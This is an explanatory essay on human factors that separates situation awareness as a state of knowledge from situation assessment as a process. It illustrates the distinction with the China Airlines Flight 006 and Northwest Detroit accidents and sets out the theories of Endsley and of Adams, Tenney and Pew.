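# Situation awareness as a state of knowledge and situation assessment as a process

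## What the two terms mean

Situation awareness is what a person knows about a changing situation at a given moment. For a pilot, it includes where the aircraft is, what the engines are doing, and what will probably happen next. Situation assessment is the activity that produces this knowledge by looking, asking, interpreting, and checking again when things change. Both terms belong to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in the field often call the knowledge the product and the activity the process.

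Mica Endsley, whose account of the subject many other researchers start from, reserves "situation awareness" for "a state of knowledge" in a 1995 paper and calls the process "situation assessment". Other writers define awareness as the process, or as both the process and the state. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, a web introduction for people in safety-critical industries, quotes a passage from Endsley's paper, but describes awareness as a continuous process before the quotation and as a product of processes after it. The distinction matters when somebody has to decide whether a particular person was aware of a particular thing.

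### A pilot, an autopilot and a fading engine

Suppose an airliner is cruising on autopilot and the outermost engine on the right wing loses power slowly, without a bang. The left engines push harder than the right, so the nose tends to swing right and the right wing tends to drop. The autopilot turns the control wheel left to hold the wings level, and turns it further as the engine fades. The pilot sees an aircraft flying straight. The signs of trouble are an engine gauge, a falling airspeed and the angle of a control wheel that nobody is holding. If the pilot then switches off the autopilot without taking over its correction, the aircraft rolls.

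Engines do fail like this. The FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009), a report from the US aviation regulator on training pilots to handle engine trouble, includes a video script warning that an engine can "quietly decay to zero thrust". The work drew on an industry database of 79 accidents and serious incidents in which a crew responded wrongly to an engine problem. In three, the crew did not recognise the uneven thrust until the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went out of control.

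The best-documented case is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft was at 41,000 feet when its right outboard engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, the engine stopped producing power. The autopilot could move the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll, but not the rudder, which is the proper remedy for uneven thrust. So it kept turning the control wheel further left, from between 6 and 10 degrees at first to almost 23 degrees at the end. The heading drifted by only about 4 degrees over nearly three minutes.

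The captain knew that the engine had flamed out, because the flight engineer had told him and he had seen its gauges fail to respond. He was watching the airspeed fall, and he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It fell into cloud and came under control again at about 9,500 feet.

### What there is to know, and what the pilot brings to it

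Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels, and the National Academies' *Situation Awareness*, a chapter on designing displays for US infantry soldiers, uses the same division. The first level is perceiving the elements of a situation. For example, a pilot has noticed that one engine gauge reads low. The second is comprehending what those elements mean. The pilot understands that thrust is uneven and that the autopilot is compensating. The third is projecting what will happen next. The pilot expects the aircraft to roll if the autopilot disengages before anyone has applied rudder. In Endsley's scheme, all three levels are grades of knowledge, although their names sound like activities.

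A pilot reaches the second and third levels with the help of a mental model, which is lasting general knowledge of how a system works. A 747 captain's mental model includes the facts that a failed outboard engine pulls the nose to one side and that the autopilot cannot use the rudder. A situation model is the pilot's current picture of a particular flight, for example that the number four engine has failed, the speed is dropping and the wings are level. Usage varies a little between authors. The National Academies, for instance, use a person's "mental model of the surrounding situation" to mean the situation model.

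The mental model can be sound while the situation model is wrong. The NTSB thought that a captain with this much experience of the 747 should have known how the lost engine would affect the aircraft and what the autopilot could not do about it. Perhaps he did know, and could have explained it in a classroom, but his picture of the flight still left out the bank. A situation model also goes out of date. Early in the sequence, the captain's attitude display, which shows pitch and bank, read wings level or nearly level, so a belief that the aircraft was level would have been true. A couple of minutes later, the same belief was dangerously false, and it could have become so without any change in the captain's thinking.

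In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, a 1990 paper written for a NASA project, Adams and Pew restrict "situational awareness" to a pilot's active, working knowledge, which at any moment is a small part of everything the pilot has ever learned. They note that people also use the term, especially after an accident, for the information a pilot ought to have had, but they reject that use. In their view, awareness belongs to people, so a cockpit display can contain a fact that no one in the cockpit is aware of.

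### Why automation made the difference matter

The term "situation awareness" came out of military aviation. By the end of the 1980s, NATO's aerospace research group had held a symposium on it, and airliner designers had adopted it because cockpits were changing. The crew of an older airliner might have had to deal with as many as 400 gauges and instruments. The new "glass cockpits" replaced these with half a dozen screens, and computers took over many of the crew's tasks. One pilot told Adams and Pew that in the old cockpits "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on." Adams and Pew concluded that the new equipment had shifted the workload rather than removed it, since pilots had less to do by hand but needed more discipline and thought to monitor the machines.

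Automation turned the pilot into an overseer, whose job is to monitor an automated system and step in when it fails. A pilot who flies by hand with a failing engine has to keep correcting for it. The pilot can feel from the growing force on the controls that something is wrong, and everyone else can see from the corrections that the pilot has noticed. The activity, the knowledge and the action more or less occur together. Overseers are hard to judge because, while the autopilot is flying, their hands are idle whether or not they understand the situation. An evaluator can only judge what the overseer watches or what the overseer knows, and these can differ.

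An overseer is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the automation is doing and are therefore slow to notice or correct its failures. The NTSB described the captain of Flight 006 in nearly the same words, saying he let himself stay "removed from the 'control loop'" by leaving the autopilot on. Because his hands were off the controls, he could judge the aircraft's attitude only by sight, and he did not regularly scan the control wheel, which had turned. The National Academies list three suspected reasons why automation lowers awareness: people grow complacent when they only monitor, they take in less when they receive information passively, and the automation changes or removes the feedback they used to get. Flight 006 clearly involved lost feedback. It is harder to tell from the record whether the captain was also complacent, though the board concluded that he relied on the autopilot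 too much.

### Four cases

In the earlier example of the engine losing power, the pilot may or may not have checked the instruments, and may or may not know that the engine is losing power. This gives four possible cases.

| The pilot | If awareness is the knowledge | If awareness is the activity |
|---|---|---|
| checked the instruments and knows | aware | aware |
| checked the instruments and does not know | not aware | aware |
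| did not check but knows (heard it from a colleague, inferred it or guessed right) | aware | not aware |
| neither checked nor knows | not aware | not aware |

The two definitions agree on the top and bottom rows. A pilot who looked and knows is aware under both, and one who neither looked nor knows is unaware under both. Separate terms are needed only for cases where the definitions disagree.

The two definitions differ in the middle rows, and Flight 006 provides a real example of each row. During the dive, the flight engineer looked at the gauges for the three good engines, moved their throttles, saw no response and wrongly concluded that these engines had failed too. They were running near idle, and engines respond slowly in the thin, cold air at that height. The relief captain, by contrast, learned something true without checking. He was resting in a bunk at the back of the flight deck,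 where he could not see any flight instruments, and heard the flight engineer announce that the engine had flamed out.

It is fair to object that the engineer's assessment was simply poor, since interpreting a gauge is as much a part of assessment as looking at it. The NTSB pointed out that the aircraft still had electrical power from its generators, which should have alerted him that at least some of the engines were running. Adams and Pew also use "situational assessment" for a mostly mental process, in which a familiar signal calls up the background knowledge that gives it meaning. The second row still holds, however. If a gauge sticks at its normal reading while an engine is failing, a pilot who checks it on schedule and reasons correctly from it has done nothing wrong, but still does not know that the engine is failing.

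The third row also depends on how situation assessment is defined. Listening to a colleague is a way of getting information, and inferring something is mental work, so a broad definition would include both. But the pilot in this row has not done any visible checking that an observer or a camera could confirm. The lucky guess is a stranger case because few people would ordinarily call it knowledge, yet this pilot would answer correctly if asked which engine was failing, and a test that scores answers against the facts would mark it correct.

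The National Academies argue that, unless the workload is very high, how hard people work and how much they know can vary independently. Someone may work hard and misread what they find, while someone with a well-designed display may know a great deal with little effort. This suggests that the middle rows can occur, but the National Academies don't count how often they do. Engineers seem to create cases in the third row on purpose. Chicatelli, Rinehart and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of Asymmetric Thrust Detection with Demonstration in a Real-Time Simulation Testbed*, tested three methods for detecting uneven thrust automatically, so that a warning could alert the crew. Such a warning would inform a pilot who had not looked at the engine gauges. It improves awareness if awareness means knowledge, but not if it means the activity of checking, which may even decline if pilots come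 to wait for the alert.

The table also has to be filled in separately for each fact. As the aircraft rolled, the captain of Flight 006 belonged in the top row for the dead engine and in the bottom row for the steepness of the bank. He said he was aware of some bank to the right, but he did not observe the attitude display, although it was directly beside the airspeed indicator he was staring at. Saying only that he "had" or "lacked" situation awareness would hide this difference.

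### How the flight ends is a separate matter

Nothing in the table depends on whether the aircraft lands safely. All 274 people on Flight 006 survived, two with serious injuries, but their survival is poor evidence that the captain knew what his aircraft was doing. He regained control after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, where he could see the horizon again. If the cloud had reached much lower, the same crew with the same gaps in their knowledge would have had far less height in which to recover. The same engine had also lost thrust on two flights earlier that week, and both times the aircraft continued to its destination without further incident.

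A pilot can also check everything, understand everything and still lose the aircraft, because the problem has no solution or because the pilot carries out the right decision badly. The National Academies note that in simulator tests, results such as kills and losses indicate awareness only indirectly, because so much else affects them. Soldiers can also make up for a bad display by trying harder, and then the fault doesn't show in their scores. The state of knowledge, the process of getting it and the outcome are therefore three separate things, and any of the four pilots in the table might or might not land safely.

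The choice between the two definitions determines, among other practical matters, what researchers measure. A researcher who defines situation awareness as knowledge will ask pilots about the situation and score their answers, while one who defines it as an activity will record where they look. Neither measure can replace the other, because researchers cannot tell from eye-tracking data how a pilot interpreted a gauge, or from a correct answer how the pilot arrived at it.

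The choice also decides what counts as a failure. Incident reports often list "loss of situation awareness" as a cause, a phrase that Human Factors 101 considers nearly a synonym for "human error". It could describe a pilot who never looked or one who looked carefully at a stuck gauge, and these call for different remedies. When the automation works and there is no failure to investigate, it is still an open question whether an employer or a regulator should judge the person overseeing it by what they know or by how well they keep watch.

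## Endsley's case for defining situation awareness as knowledge

In 1988, while working on fighter cockpits, Endsley published the definition that most later writers quote. She defined situation awareness as "perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", together with "comprehension of their meaning" and "projection of their status in the near future". The elements are whatever matters to the job, so a pilot's include terrain, other aircraft and the state of the engines, while an anaesthetist's include the patient's pulse. The volume of time and space limits the list, so an airliner's crew doesn't need to be aware of a thunderstorm 2,000 miles behind them.

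That definition does not include the word "knowledge", but in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) Endsley distinguishes situation awareness, "as a state of knowledge, from the processes used to achieve that state". She writes that these processes "may vary widely among individuals and contexts", and calls them either situation assessment or "the process of achieving, acquiring, or maintaining situation awareness". She counts only knowledge of the changing situation as situation awareness, and leaves out rules, procedures and checklists because they stay much the same from one flight to the next.

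Endsley is defining terms here rather than reporting a discovery, and a researcher may define a term as she likes if she then uses it consistently. One of her choices was unfortunate, though, because the longer name for the process contains "situation awareness". An instruction to "maintain situation awareness" could therefore mean that a pilot should know certain things or that the pilot should keep checking.

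### Different routes to the same knowledge

One reason for the separation, given in the 1995 passage, is that people find out about the same situation in different ways. Three pilots may all know that the number four engine is losing power. One read the gauge during a routine scan, another heard the flight engineer mention it, and the third noticed the control wheel turning slowly and worked out why. If awareness were the process of finding out, a researcher would have to say that the three differ in awareness or choose one method as the proper one. Differences in experience add to the problem. A veteran may recognise in two glances a pattern that a trainee needs a minute to find, so the trainee would seem more aware if the researcher measured only effort.

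This is a good argument for having two terms, but a weaker one for using "awareness" to mean the knowledge. Cooking also varies widely among individuals and contexts, yet it is still an activity, and what people know varies too. Ordinary English probably supports Endsley's choice better than variation does. We can say that a pilot checks a gauge carefully or twice, but not that a pilot is aware of a fact carefully or twice. Grammatically, "being aware" works like "being tired" or "being in debt", which describe conditions.

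### Knowledge has an answer key

A more practical reason is that a researcher can score knowledge against the facts. The simulator's computer records the altitude, the heading and the thrust of each engine. If a pilot says that the aircraft is at 38,000 feet when it is at 41,000, the researcher can record an error of 3,000 feet without having to interpret the answer. In the same year as the definition, Endsley was developing SAGAT, a test based on this principle in which a researcher stops a simulation and asks the operator about the simulated situation.

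Activity has no comparable set of correct answers. Suppose a pilot looks at the altimeter every eight seconds. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast the altitude can change, what else needs watching, and whether the autopilot has been reliable so far. A researcher can compare the pilot's scan with an expert's or with the one in a training manual, but then the standard is somebody's opinion of good practice. Even if that opinion is sound, it is a different sort of standard from the altitude recorded by the computer.

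The advantage is clearest for the lowest of Endsley's three levels and shrinks at the higher ones. Comprehension concerns what the elements mean for the operator's goals, so someone has to decide which interpretation was right, and two experienced captains may disagree about whether a situation was already an emergency. Projection, the third level, is harder still to assess because the predicted events have not yet happened when the pilot answers. A pilot may sensibly predict that the aircraft will stay level and be wrong because of an unforeseeable gust. Or a pilot may predict that the aircraft is about to roll and prevent it by applying rudder, making the prediction wrong by acting well on it. To score such an answer fairly, a researcher has to ask what would have happened without the pilot's intervention, or what a well-informed person would have predicted at the time. In the commentary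 *Situation Awareness*, Christopher Wickens (2015), an engineering psychologist who strongly endorses the concept's usefulness, singles out projection as both important and difficult.

Somebody also has to choose the questions, because a flight contains indefinitely many facts and some, such as the cabin temperature, matter little to the pilot's job. Endsley starts from the operator's goals and works out which facts the job requires, with help from people who do it. This is sensible, but it makes an awareness score depend on a prior judgement about relevance as well as on the facts.

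### Awareness, decision and performance

Endsley also separates situation awareness from what people do with it. Her slides for an aviation audience, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, show awareness leading to decision making and decision making leading to performance. In her 1995 paper, she argues that different factors affect each stage, so researchers should examine each separately. A crew that understands its situation accurately may still choose the wrong action, for instance because it was not trained for that situation. On this account, good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it.

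Endsley's 1995 paper cites her earlier study of simulated air combat, in which better awareness went with better performance only among pilots who had the technical and tactical means to use what they knew. Pilots with poor awareness did not necessarily do badly if they realised how little they knew and flew more cautiously. An evaluator who looked only at the results would have judged those cautious pilots to be well informed.

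Endsley's review chapter *Theoretical Underpinnings of Situation Awareness* (2000) reports a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% of cases involved poor decisions even though the crews appeared to have adequate awareness for the decision. A better display would probably not have prevented those accidents, since the crews already had the information it could have given them. They needed better training, better procedures or perhaps a different temperament.

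The better-known figure is in the slides, where Endsley names situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88% of the major airline accidents between 1989 and 1992 that involved human error, and cites a 1991 review of 175 military mishaps by Hartel, Smith and Prince in which it was the leading factor. The 88% and the 26.6% probably come from the same review of airline accidents. If they are shares of the same total, they add up to 114.6%, so at least 14.6% of the accidents must belong to both groups. This can happen because a crew may be wrong about their position at one point and, ten minutes later, know everything relevant and still choose badly. Because the groups can overlap, subtracting one figure from the other would not show how many accidents were really about awareness.

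The 26.6% is a rough estimate of frequency. The word "appeared" matters because whoever classifies an accident has to infer what the crew knew from recordings, instrument data and the memories of any survivors. If a captain says "we've lost number four", the reader of the transcript can be fairly confident that he knew about the engine, but if he says nothing, the reader has to guess. Hindsight makes guessing harder, because the fatal decision looks foolish to someone who knows how the flight ended, and who may therefore assume either that the crew could not have understood the situation or that they must have. The reader also starts with separate categories for awareness and decision, so some accidents will end up in each almost regardless of how sharp the boundary is. The figure is still more than enough evidence that a crew can understand the situation and decide badly, because a single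 clear case would show this.

The 26.6% figure is weaker evidence on whether awareness is knowledge or an activity. A pilot who has checked every instrument can also make a bad decision afterwards, so someone who defines awareness as checking can accept the figure without changing that definition. Endsley's argument from accidents separates awareness from the decisions that follow it, but only the arguments about different routes and scoring separate it from the process of assessment that comes before.

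In her slides, Endsley advises improving awareness as the way to improve decisions and performance. That cannot be the whole remedy if about a quarter of these accidents involved people who seem to have known enough, though it will often help, particularly if poor awareness is the more common problem.

### The process inside the model

Although Endsley defines situation awareness as knowledge, much of her theory concerns how people acquire it. The main diagram in the 1995 paper has the three levels of awareness in the middle. The state of the environment feeds into them, they feed into decision and action, and action changes the environment, which the person then perceives again. She surrounds this loop with factors that help or hinder it, such as goals, expectations, training, workload and equipment design. The diagram also includes attention and memory, which limit how much a person can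 take in and hold.

Endsley's 2000 diagram separates the processes of assessment from the awareness they produce, and she explains that this awareness in turn guides assessment. In the example of the fading engine, a pilot notices that the airspeed is falling although nobody has touched the throttles, so the pilot looks at the engine gauges and sees that number four reads low. Now the pilot knows which engine is weak, expects the aircraft to pull to the right, and looks at the control wheel to see how much the autopilot is correcting.

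The same loop can also keep a mistake from being corrected. A pilot who is wrongly sure that the wings are level has little reason to check the attitude display, and so never sees the reading that would correct the belief. Someone overseeing a system can lose track of its state in this way while still feeling well informed.

Endsley can accept all of this without calling the loop itself "awareness". Payments change a bank balance, and people look at the balance when deciding what to spend, so each affects the other. Yet the balance at any given moment is an amount of money, distinct from the payments that changed it. Situation awareness, as Endsley defines it, is like the balance because it is what a person knows at a given moment. Knowledge of a trend also fits this definition. A pilot has to compare readings taken at different times to learn that the airspeed is falling, but after comparing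 them, the pilot knows at a particular moment that it is falling.

Showing that product and process depend on each other does not show that they are the same thing. In *Situation awareness systems, states and processes* (2015), Jonas Lundberg argues that descriptions of awareness as a state, as a process and as a system are interdependent, and that states of awareness emerge as people explore situations. He still needs separate names for the state and the exploring to make this argument. The real disagreement with Endsley is over whether the state makes sense, or is of any use, when a researcher separates it from the process. Adams, Tenney and Pew come closer to the view that it does not, building on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's cycle in which knowledge directs exploration and exploration revises knowledge.

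### Process words in the definition of a product

The more awkward objection is that Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness lists perception, comprehension and projection, which are all things that people do. In 1992, Yvette Tenney and colleagues classified it among the definitions that stress process. That was a reasonable reading of the wording, and Endsley did not state that awareness is a state of knowledge until 1995.

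Endsley's 1988 definition is ambiguous because "perception", "comprehension" and "projection" can each mean either an activity or its result. In the same way, "translation" means the work in "the translation took a year" and a book in "the translation is on the shelf". Endsley's nouns could therefore describe someone who knows which elements are present, what they mean and what they will probably do next, or someone who is noticing, interpreting and forecasting. The definition on its own does not favour the first reading, which she later chose.

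If Endsley meant the activity, she would have to call the pilot with the stuck gauge aware, because that pilot has perceived an element, interpreted it and made a forecast, as the definition requires. Yet the pilot would answer her test incorrectly. If she meant the result, the pilot has failed at the first step, because the relevant element is the engine and the pilot does not know its state.

The words "perception" and "comprehension" give some support to Endsley's definition of situation awareness as knowledge, because both usually imply success. People do not normally say that someone who has the meaning wrong comprehends it. "Projection" does not imply success, since a wrong forecast is still a forecast. Endsley also uses "knowledge" less strictly than a philosopher would. She writes of awareness that is incomplete or inaccurate, whereas strictly speaking nobody can know something false.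 Her "state of knowledge" is best understood as the situation model, which may be better or worse and can be scored against the facts in a test.

Endsley kept the 1988 definition and explained it, although she could have removed the ambiguity by rewriting it, for instance as knowledge of the elements, their meaning and their probable status in the near future. Her explanation is clear, but slides, manuals and textbooks quote the definition without it, and their readers can reasonably take its three levels for three steps of a procedure. Some summaries of her model describe the first level as gathering information.

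### The 2015 reply

By 2015 several researchers had published criticisms of the model, and the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* gave much of an issue to the dispute. Endsley (2015), then at the US Air Force, opened the exchange with *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, which argues that the criticisms rest on misreadings. SA Technologies, the company she founded, lists a further article by her, *Final Reflections*, which closes the exchange.

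One complaint was that the model is linear, as if people first perceived everything, then understood it, and only then looked ahead. Endsley answers that the levels are grades of awareness and that people need not reach them in order. Someone who understands a situation can use that understanding to decide which data to look for, or to fill in missing data. For example, a pilot who suspects uneven thrust will expect one gauge to read low before looking at any of them. This is a fair defence and fits her definition, because levels that describe how much a person knows need not describe the order in which the person learned it.

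The other complaint was that the model is static. Endsley replies that it contains "a dynamic feedback loop for gathering information and acting on the environment". The 1995 diagram does include this loop, but in little detail. An arrow from the environment to the person shows that information arrives, but readers have to turn to the text for most of what is interesting about how people explore by asking, testing or rearranging the things in front of them. Readers who want a detailed account of this activity may still find that Endsley says less about it than about the knowledge.

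Neither answer meets the objection that Tenney and colleagues' classification raises. Critics who call the model static think it has too little process, and Endsley can answer them by pointing to the loop. But the 1988 definition seems to include too much process, and the loop does not help with that. Learning that the model is full of activity may even make a reader more inclined to take "perception" as an activity. The 1995 passage and Endsley's consistent application of it do answer the objection. Her tests, for instance, score answers. In the 2015 article she also agrees with Adams and Pew that unnoticed data on a display are not awareness, and she says the same of the reminders and working methods that operators devise to keep track of things. A marker that a pilot sets on the altimeter to show the assigned altitude is a useful aid, but in Endsley's terms it is not part of the pilot's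 awareness.

That consistency has a drawback. A pilot may not remember the exact fuel figure because the gauge is directly ahead and takes half a second to read. If asked for the figure with the display covered, the pilot cannot answer, and so lacks awareness of it on Endsley's definition. Many people would say that the pilot has the fuel well under control. Endsley can reply that being able to find something out differs from knowing it, and that the difference becomes important when the gauge fails or there is no time to read it. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one an employer cares about depends on the job.

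Arguments of this kind can establish whether Endsley's terms are clear and whether she uses them consistently. She mostly uses them consistently, provided that the reader interprets the 1988 sentence in light of the 1995 passage. Her texts cannot establish that anyone can measure the state she describes. Questions put to a pilot in a paused simulator might mainly test memory, or the pilot might answer from a general idea of how flights usually go. A consistent definition also doesn't make awareness a good predictor of anything. The number of studies is weaker support than it looks, because researchers who define awareness as knowledge and then measure it with questions will get scores for knowledge whether or not the definition is good. It would be stronger evidence if people who scored well went on to catch a failure sooner than equally trained people who scored badly.

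## Adams, Tenney and Pew on state and process as one cycle

Marilyn Adams, Yvette Tenney and Richard Pew agree with Endsley that a pilot's knowledge is distinct from the process of acquiring it, but they disagree with her about how well anyone can understand the knowledge without considering the process. Adams and Pew worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the group developed its view through work on airline cockpits that NASA helped to fund.

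The theory began with Adams and Pew's 1990 conference paper. According to the paper's summary in NASA's records, they called maintaining awareness "a constructive process that demands mental resources". They still wanted to improve the product of that process, "having the right kind of information in one's head when needed", but thought nobody could measure or improve the product without understanding the process. Tenney, Adams, Pew and colleagues (1992) turned the theory into proposals for experiments in *A Principled Approach to the Measurement of Situation Awareness in Commercial Aviation*. The fullest statement is Adams, Tenney and Pew's *Situation Awareness and the Cognitive Management of Complex Systems* (1995), which appeared in the same volume of the journal *Human Factors* as Endsley's theory. Routledge has since reprinted the two papers side by side in an anthology.

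In 1990 Adams and Pew reserved "situational awareness" for the pilot's active knowledge. By 1995 they and Tenney were using "situation awareness" for both the knowledge and the process.

### The cycle and its two readings

Adams, Tenney and Pew's 1995 paper takes its model from the perceptual cycle that Ulric Neisser published in 1976. The cycle has three parts: the world, the person's exploration of it, and a schema. Plant, in *The Perceptual Cycle Model of Decision Making*, describes a schema as a mental template based on experience and expectations. A person's existing knowledge directs where they look, and what they sample from the world changes that knowledge, which then directs where they look next.

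Uhlarik and Comerford (2002), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions*, illustrate this cycle with a pilot on a familiar route. Seeing a river reminds the pilot that dangerous high ground may be ahead. The pilot looks north, finds the mountain, and either keeps watching it or, if it poses no threat, goes back to the cockpit displays. Any choice of starting point for this sequence would be arbitrary.

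Uhlarik and Comerford explain that Adams, Tenney and Pew use the cycle to interpret situation awareness in two ways. As a product, it is the state of the currently active schema, while as a process, it is the current state of the whole cycle.

A description of the whole cycle helps predict what a pilot will know next, because it includes where the pilot is looking and what the pilot expects to find there. Two pilots might both believe that the wings are level and the airspeed is falling, but one is about to glance at the attitude display while the other is staring at the airspeed indicator, as the captain of Flight 006 was. If a researcher stopped the simulation and questioned them, they would get the same score, yet ten seconds later only the first might know that the aircraft was rolling.

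Endsley could reply that the first pilot must already suspect something, and that a suspicion is part of the pilot's knowledge. That is sometimes true, but a pilot may also look at the right instrument out of habit or because it sits next to a more important one, and may fail to look because a colleague is talking. Even the most thorough questions about the state of the flight would miss these influences.

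The process reading also covers more than situation assessment in Endsley's sense, because the state of the whole cycle includes the schema, whereas Endsley's term excludes the knowledge that results. A pilot who conscientiously reads a stuck gauge is aware if awareness means checking, but not if it means knowledge. On the cycle reading, an observer would report that the pilot explored well but got a misleading sample, and that the schema is therefore wrong. This report is more informative than either verdict, though it doesn't give a yes or no answer to whether the pilot is aware.

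### How quickly a pilot can know something

Adams, Tenney and Pew thought the simple cycle too crude for emergencies and other demanding situations. They divided up the schema using a theory of memory that Anthony Sanford and Simon Garrod developed in 1981 to explain how readers understand a text.

They needed such a theory to explain a puzzle about short-term memory. People in the classic experiments could hold about seven items, yet a pilot in a complicated situation seems to take account of far more. Adams and Pew answer that the experiments used unrelated and often meaningless items, whereas experience has tied the facts of a flight together. A pilot can keep a few tokens in mind, each pointing to a larger body of knowledge. "Number four engine", for instance, points to everything the pilot knows about that engine.

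See and Kuperman (1997), in *Information Warfare*, explain that Sanford and Garrod's scheme classifies information by whether it is in the reader's current focus and whether it comes from the text or from the reader's wider knowledge. Adams and Pew's version replaces the text with the flight. The table applies the scheme to a pilot following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway.

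| Part of memory | What it holds | Example during a landing | How easily it comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit focus | The few things the pilot is working on now | The glideslope indication | At once |
| Implicit focus | The rest of the pilot's picture of the current situation | How the engines should sound on an approach | Quickly, though less so |
| Latent memory of this flight | What the pilot noticed or worked out earlier | A remark the controller made an hour ago | With effort or a strong cue |
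| Latent general knowledge | What the pilot has learned in a lifetime | How the autopilot handles a failed engine | With effort or a strong cue |

This scheme makes "what the pilot knows" a matter of degree. A 747 captain who is asked in a classroom whether the autopilot can use the rudder says no at once. In the air, absorbed in a falling airspeed, the same captain may need a strong reminder before the fact comes to mind. The captain's knowledge is therefore better described by how quickly the captain can retrieve the fact and how much prompting that takes. Whether retrieval is fast enough depends on how soon the captain must act.

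Treating awareness as a product divides this table into memory that counts as awareness and memory that doesn't, though the boundary is blurred. Uhlarik and Comerford equate implicit focus with the entire active schema, part of which is also in explicit focus. A pilot's awareness therefore includes much that the pilot isn't consciously thinking about, but it excludes latent memory. Endsley could accept all this without changing her definition, since she already allows that awareness may be incomplete, and researchers can measure how long an answer takes as well as whether it is correct. The memory scheme refines the idea of awareness as a state of knowledge but doesn't make awareness an activity.

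It is less certain how far the scheme holds for pilots. Adams and Pew call their claims about the cockpit an extrapolation from research on reading, and their 1990 paper reports no experiment with pilots. They also note that an author arranges a text so that related facts arrive together, whereas a pilot receives facts in the order events happen and has to work out which ones matter. Uhlarik and Comerford object that the theory relies on concepts, such as schemata and semantic memory, that psychologists do not understand well. They make much the same objection to Endsley's model, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

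### The takeoff at Detroit

Adams and Pew's 1990 paper discusses a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 that crashed on 16 August 1987 after taking off from Detroit Metropolitan Airport with its flaps retracted. Flaps extend from the wing and give it more lift at low speed. Drawing on the accident report, Adams and Pew write that the crew began the pre-flight checklist properly but that air traffic control interrupted them before they had verified the flaps.

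The crew could still have gone back to the list. But they were unsure which taxiway to use, the runway direction had just changed, and they did not get the weather and runway conditions until they were taxiing. They also had a windshear alert, a warning of abrupt changes in the wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. When the lack of flaps began to affect the takeoff, the crew mistook the symptoms for windshear and responded accordingly. Adams and Pew thought the aircraft could have flown without flaps if the crew had handled it properly, so the misdiagnosis mattered. Pilots learn to respond to windshear with full power and a raised nose, but a wing without flaps needs more speed to stay in the air, and raising the nose reduces speed.

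An investigator could correctly list what the crew did not know: that the flaps were up, that the checklist was unfinished, and that the wing was causing the aircraft's poor performance. An employer could use this list to say that the crew had poor situation awareness.

A description of what a crew knew just before takeoff would not show why they lacked certain facts. A crew that never opened the checklist would have the same gaps as one that lost its place in it. The first crew needs stricter discipline, while the second needs a way to mark where it stopped, or a rule that an interrupted checklist starts again from the top.

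The list also doesn't account for harm caused by something the crew did know. Knowing about the windshear alert would have earned them a mark on a test of facts, but the alert also gave them a ready explanation for symptoms that had another cause. In the memory scheme, windshear was in focus when the trouble started, while the flaps had slipped into latent memory. The alert could therefore have raised the crew's score for weather awareness while reducing their chance of a correct diagnosis. The cycle explains this because what people already have in mind affects how they interpret new evidence.

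Endsley's theory can describe part of the same error. She would say that the crew failed at comprehension, her second level, and she too gives expectations a role in how people interpret what they perceive. The cycle adds a plausible reason why the symptoms, which were new information about the aircraft, did not correct the mistake. The reason remains only plausible because nobody can find out what the same crew would have done without the alert, and they had so little time that they might have missed the real cause anyway.

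### Keeping aware as a form of work

Detroit also shows what Adams and Pew mean when they call achieving awareness a special class of mental workload. The crew had several things to deal with, and each took attention from the others. Dividing attention between even two simple signal-detection tasks can make people less sensitive to the signals or leave less time for each.

Adams and Pew start from the premise that people can do several things at once but can think carefully about only one. A pilot with five demanding tasks therefore works on one and keeps four waiting. Taking them in order of arrival would be dangerous, since the latest may be the most urgent. The pilot has the additional work of re-ranking the tasks as the flight changes, and must recall some knowledge of what each task involves to rank it sensibly.

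Noticing an event adds to a pilot's workload, because to make use of it the pilot has to interrupt the current task, judge what the event means and decide how soon it needs a response. Returning to the earlier task then means reviewing how far it had got and perhaps repeating some of it. Interpreting the event thoroughly leaves less time for everything else, but rushing makes a mistake more likely. When two tasks become critical at once, the pilot has to look for a compromise that protects the flight as a whole, which takes the most thought when time is shortest.

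When designers add an alert to keep overseers informed, they also add an interruption, so a pilot may learn one fact from it and lose track of another. Adams and Pew suggest that attention shifts most easily when a person has just finished a goal or subgoal. If they are right, messages less urgent than a fire warning would be less disruptive between tasks than in the middle of a checklist.

Pew rejects the idea that researchers can measure awareness by measuring effort, even if keeping aware is itself workload. In his chapter in Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, he says that the two differ but may be correlated, and compares them to accuracy and speed. People who are fast at a task also tend to be accurate, and training usually improves both. But at a given stage of practice, a person pushed to be more accurate slows down. Similarly,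 a talented or well-trained pilot may know more with less effort, but on a particular day that same pilot has to work harder to know more. Pew therefore objects to a rating scale that includes the demand on attention in the awareness score. On this point, he separates awareness from the effort of producing it as firmly as Endsley does.

### Whether the cycle leaves out goals

Endsley objects that the account neglects goals. This is a fair objection to the diagram, which links world, schema and exploration in a complete circle but includes nothing to explain why a pilot who could look at many things looks for the runway. In Endsley's model, the operator's goals help direct attention and determine what the information means.

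The group answers much of this in its other writing. In 1990, Adams and Pew divided a pilot's activities into eight categories, such as local navigation and cabin management, and defined them by flight management goals. They put the same piece of equipment in different categories according to what the pilot wants from it. A pilot who reprograms a descent on the flight management computer is planning a route, but one trying to work out why the computer won't accept an entry is managing the computer, which Adams and Pew count as a diversion. The queue of tasks also requires goals, because a pilot can't rank tasks without some purpose.

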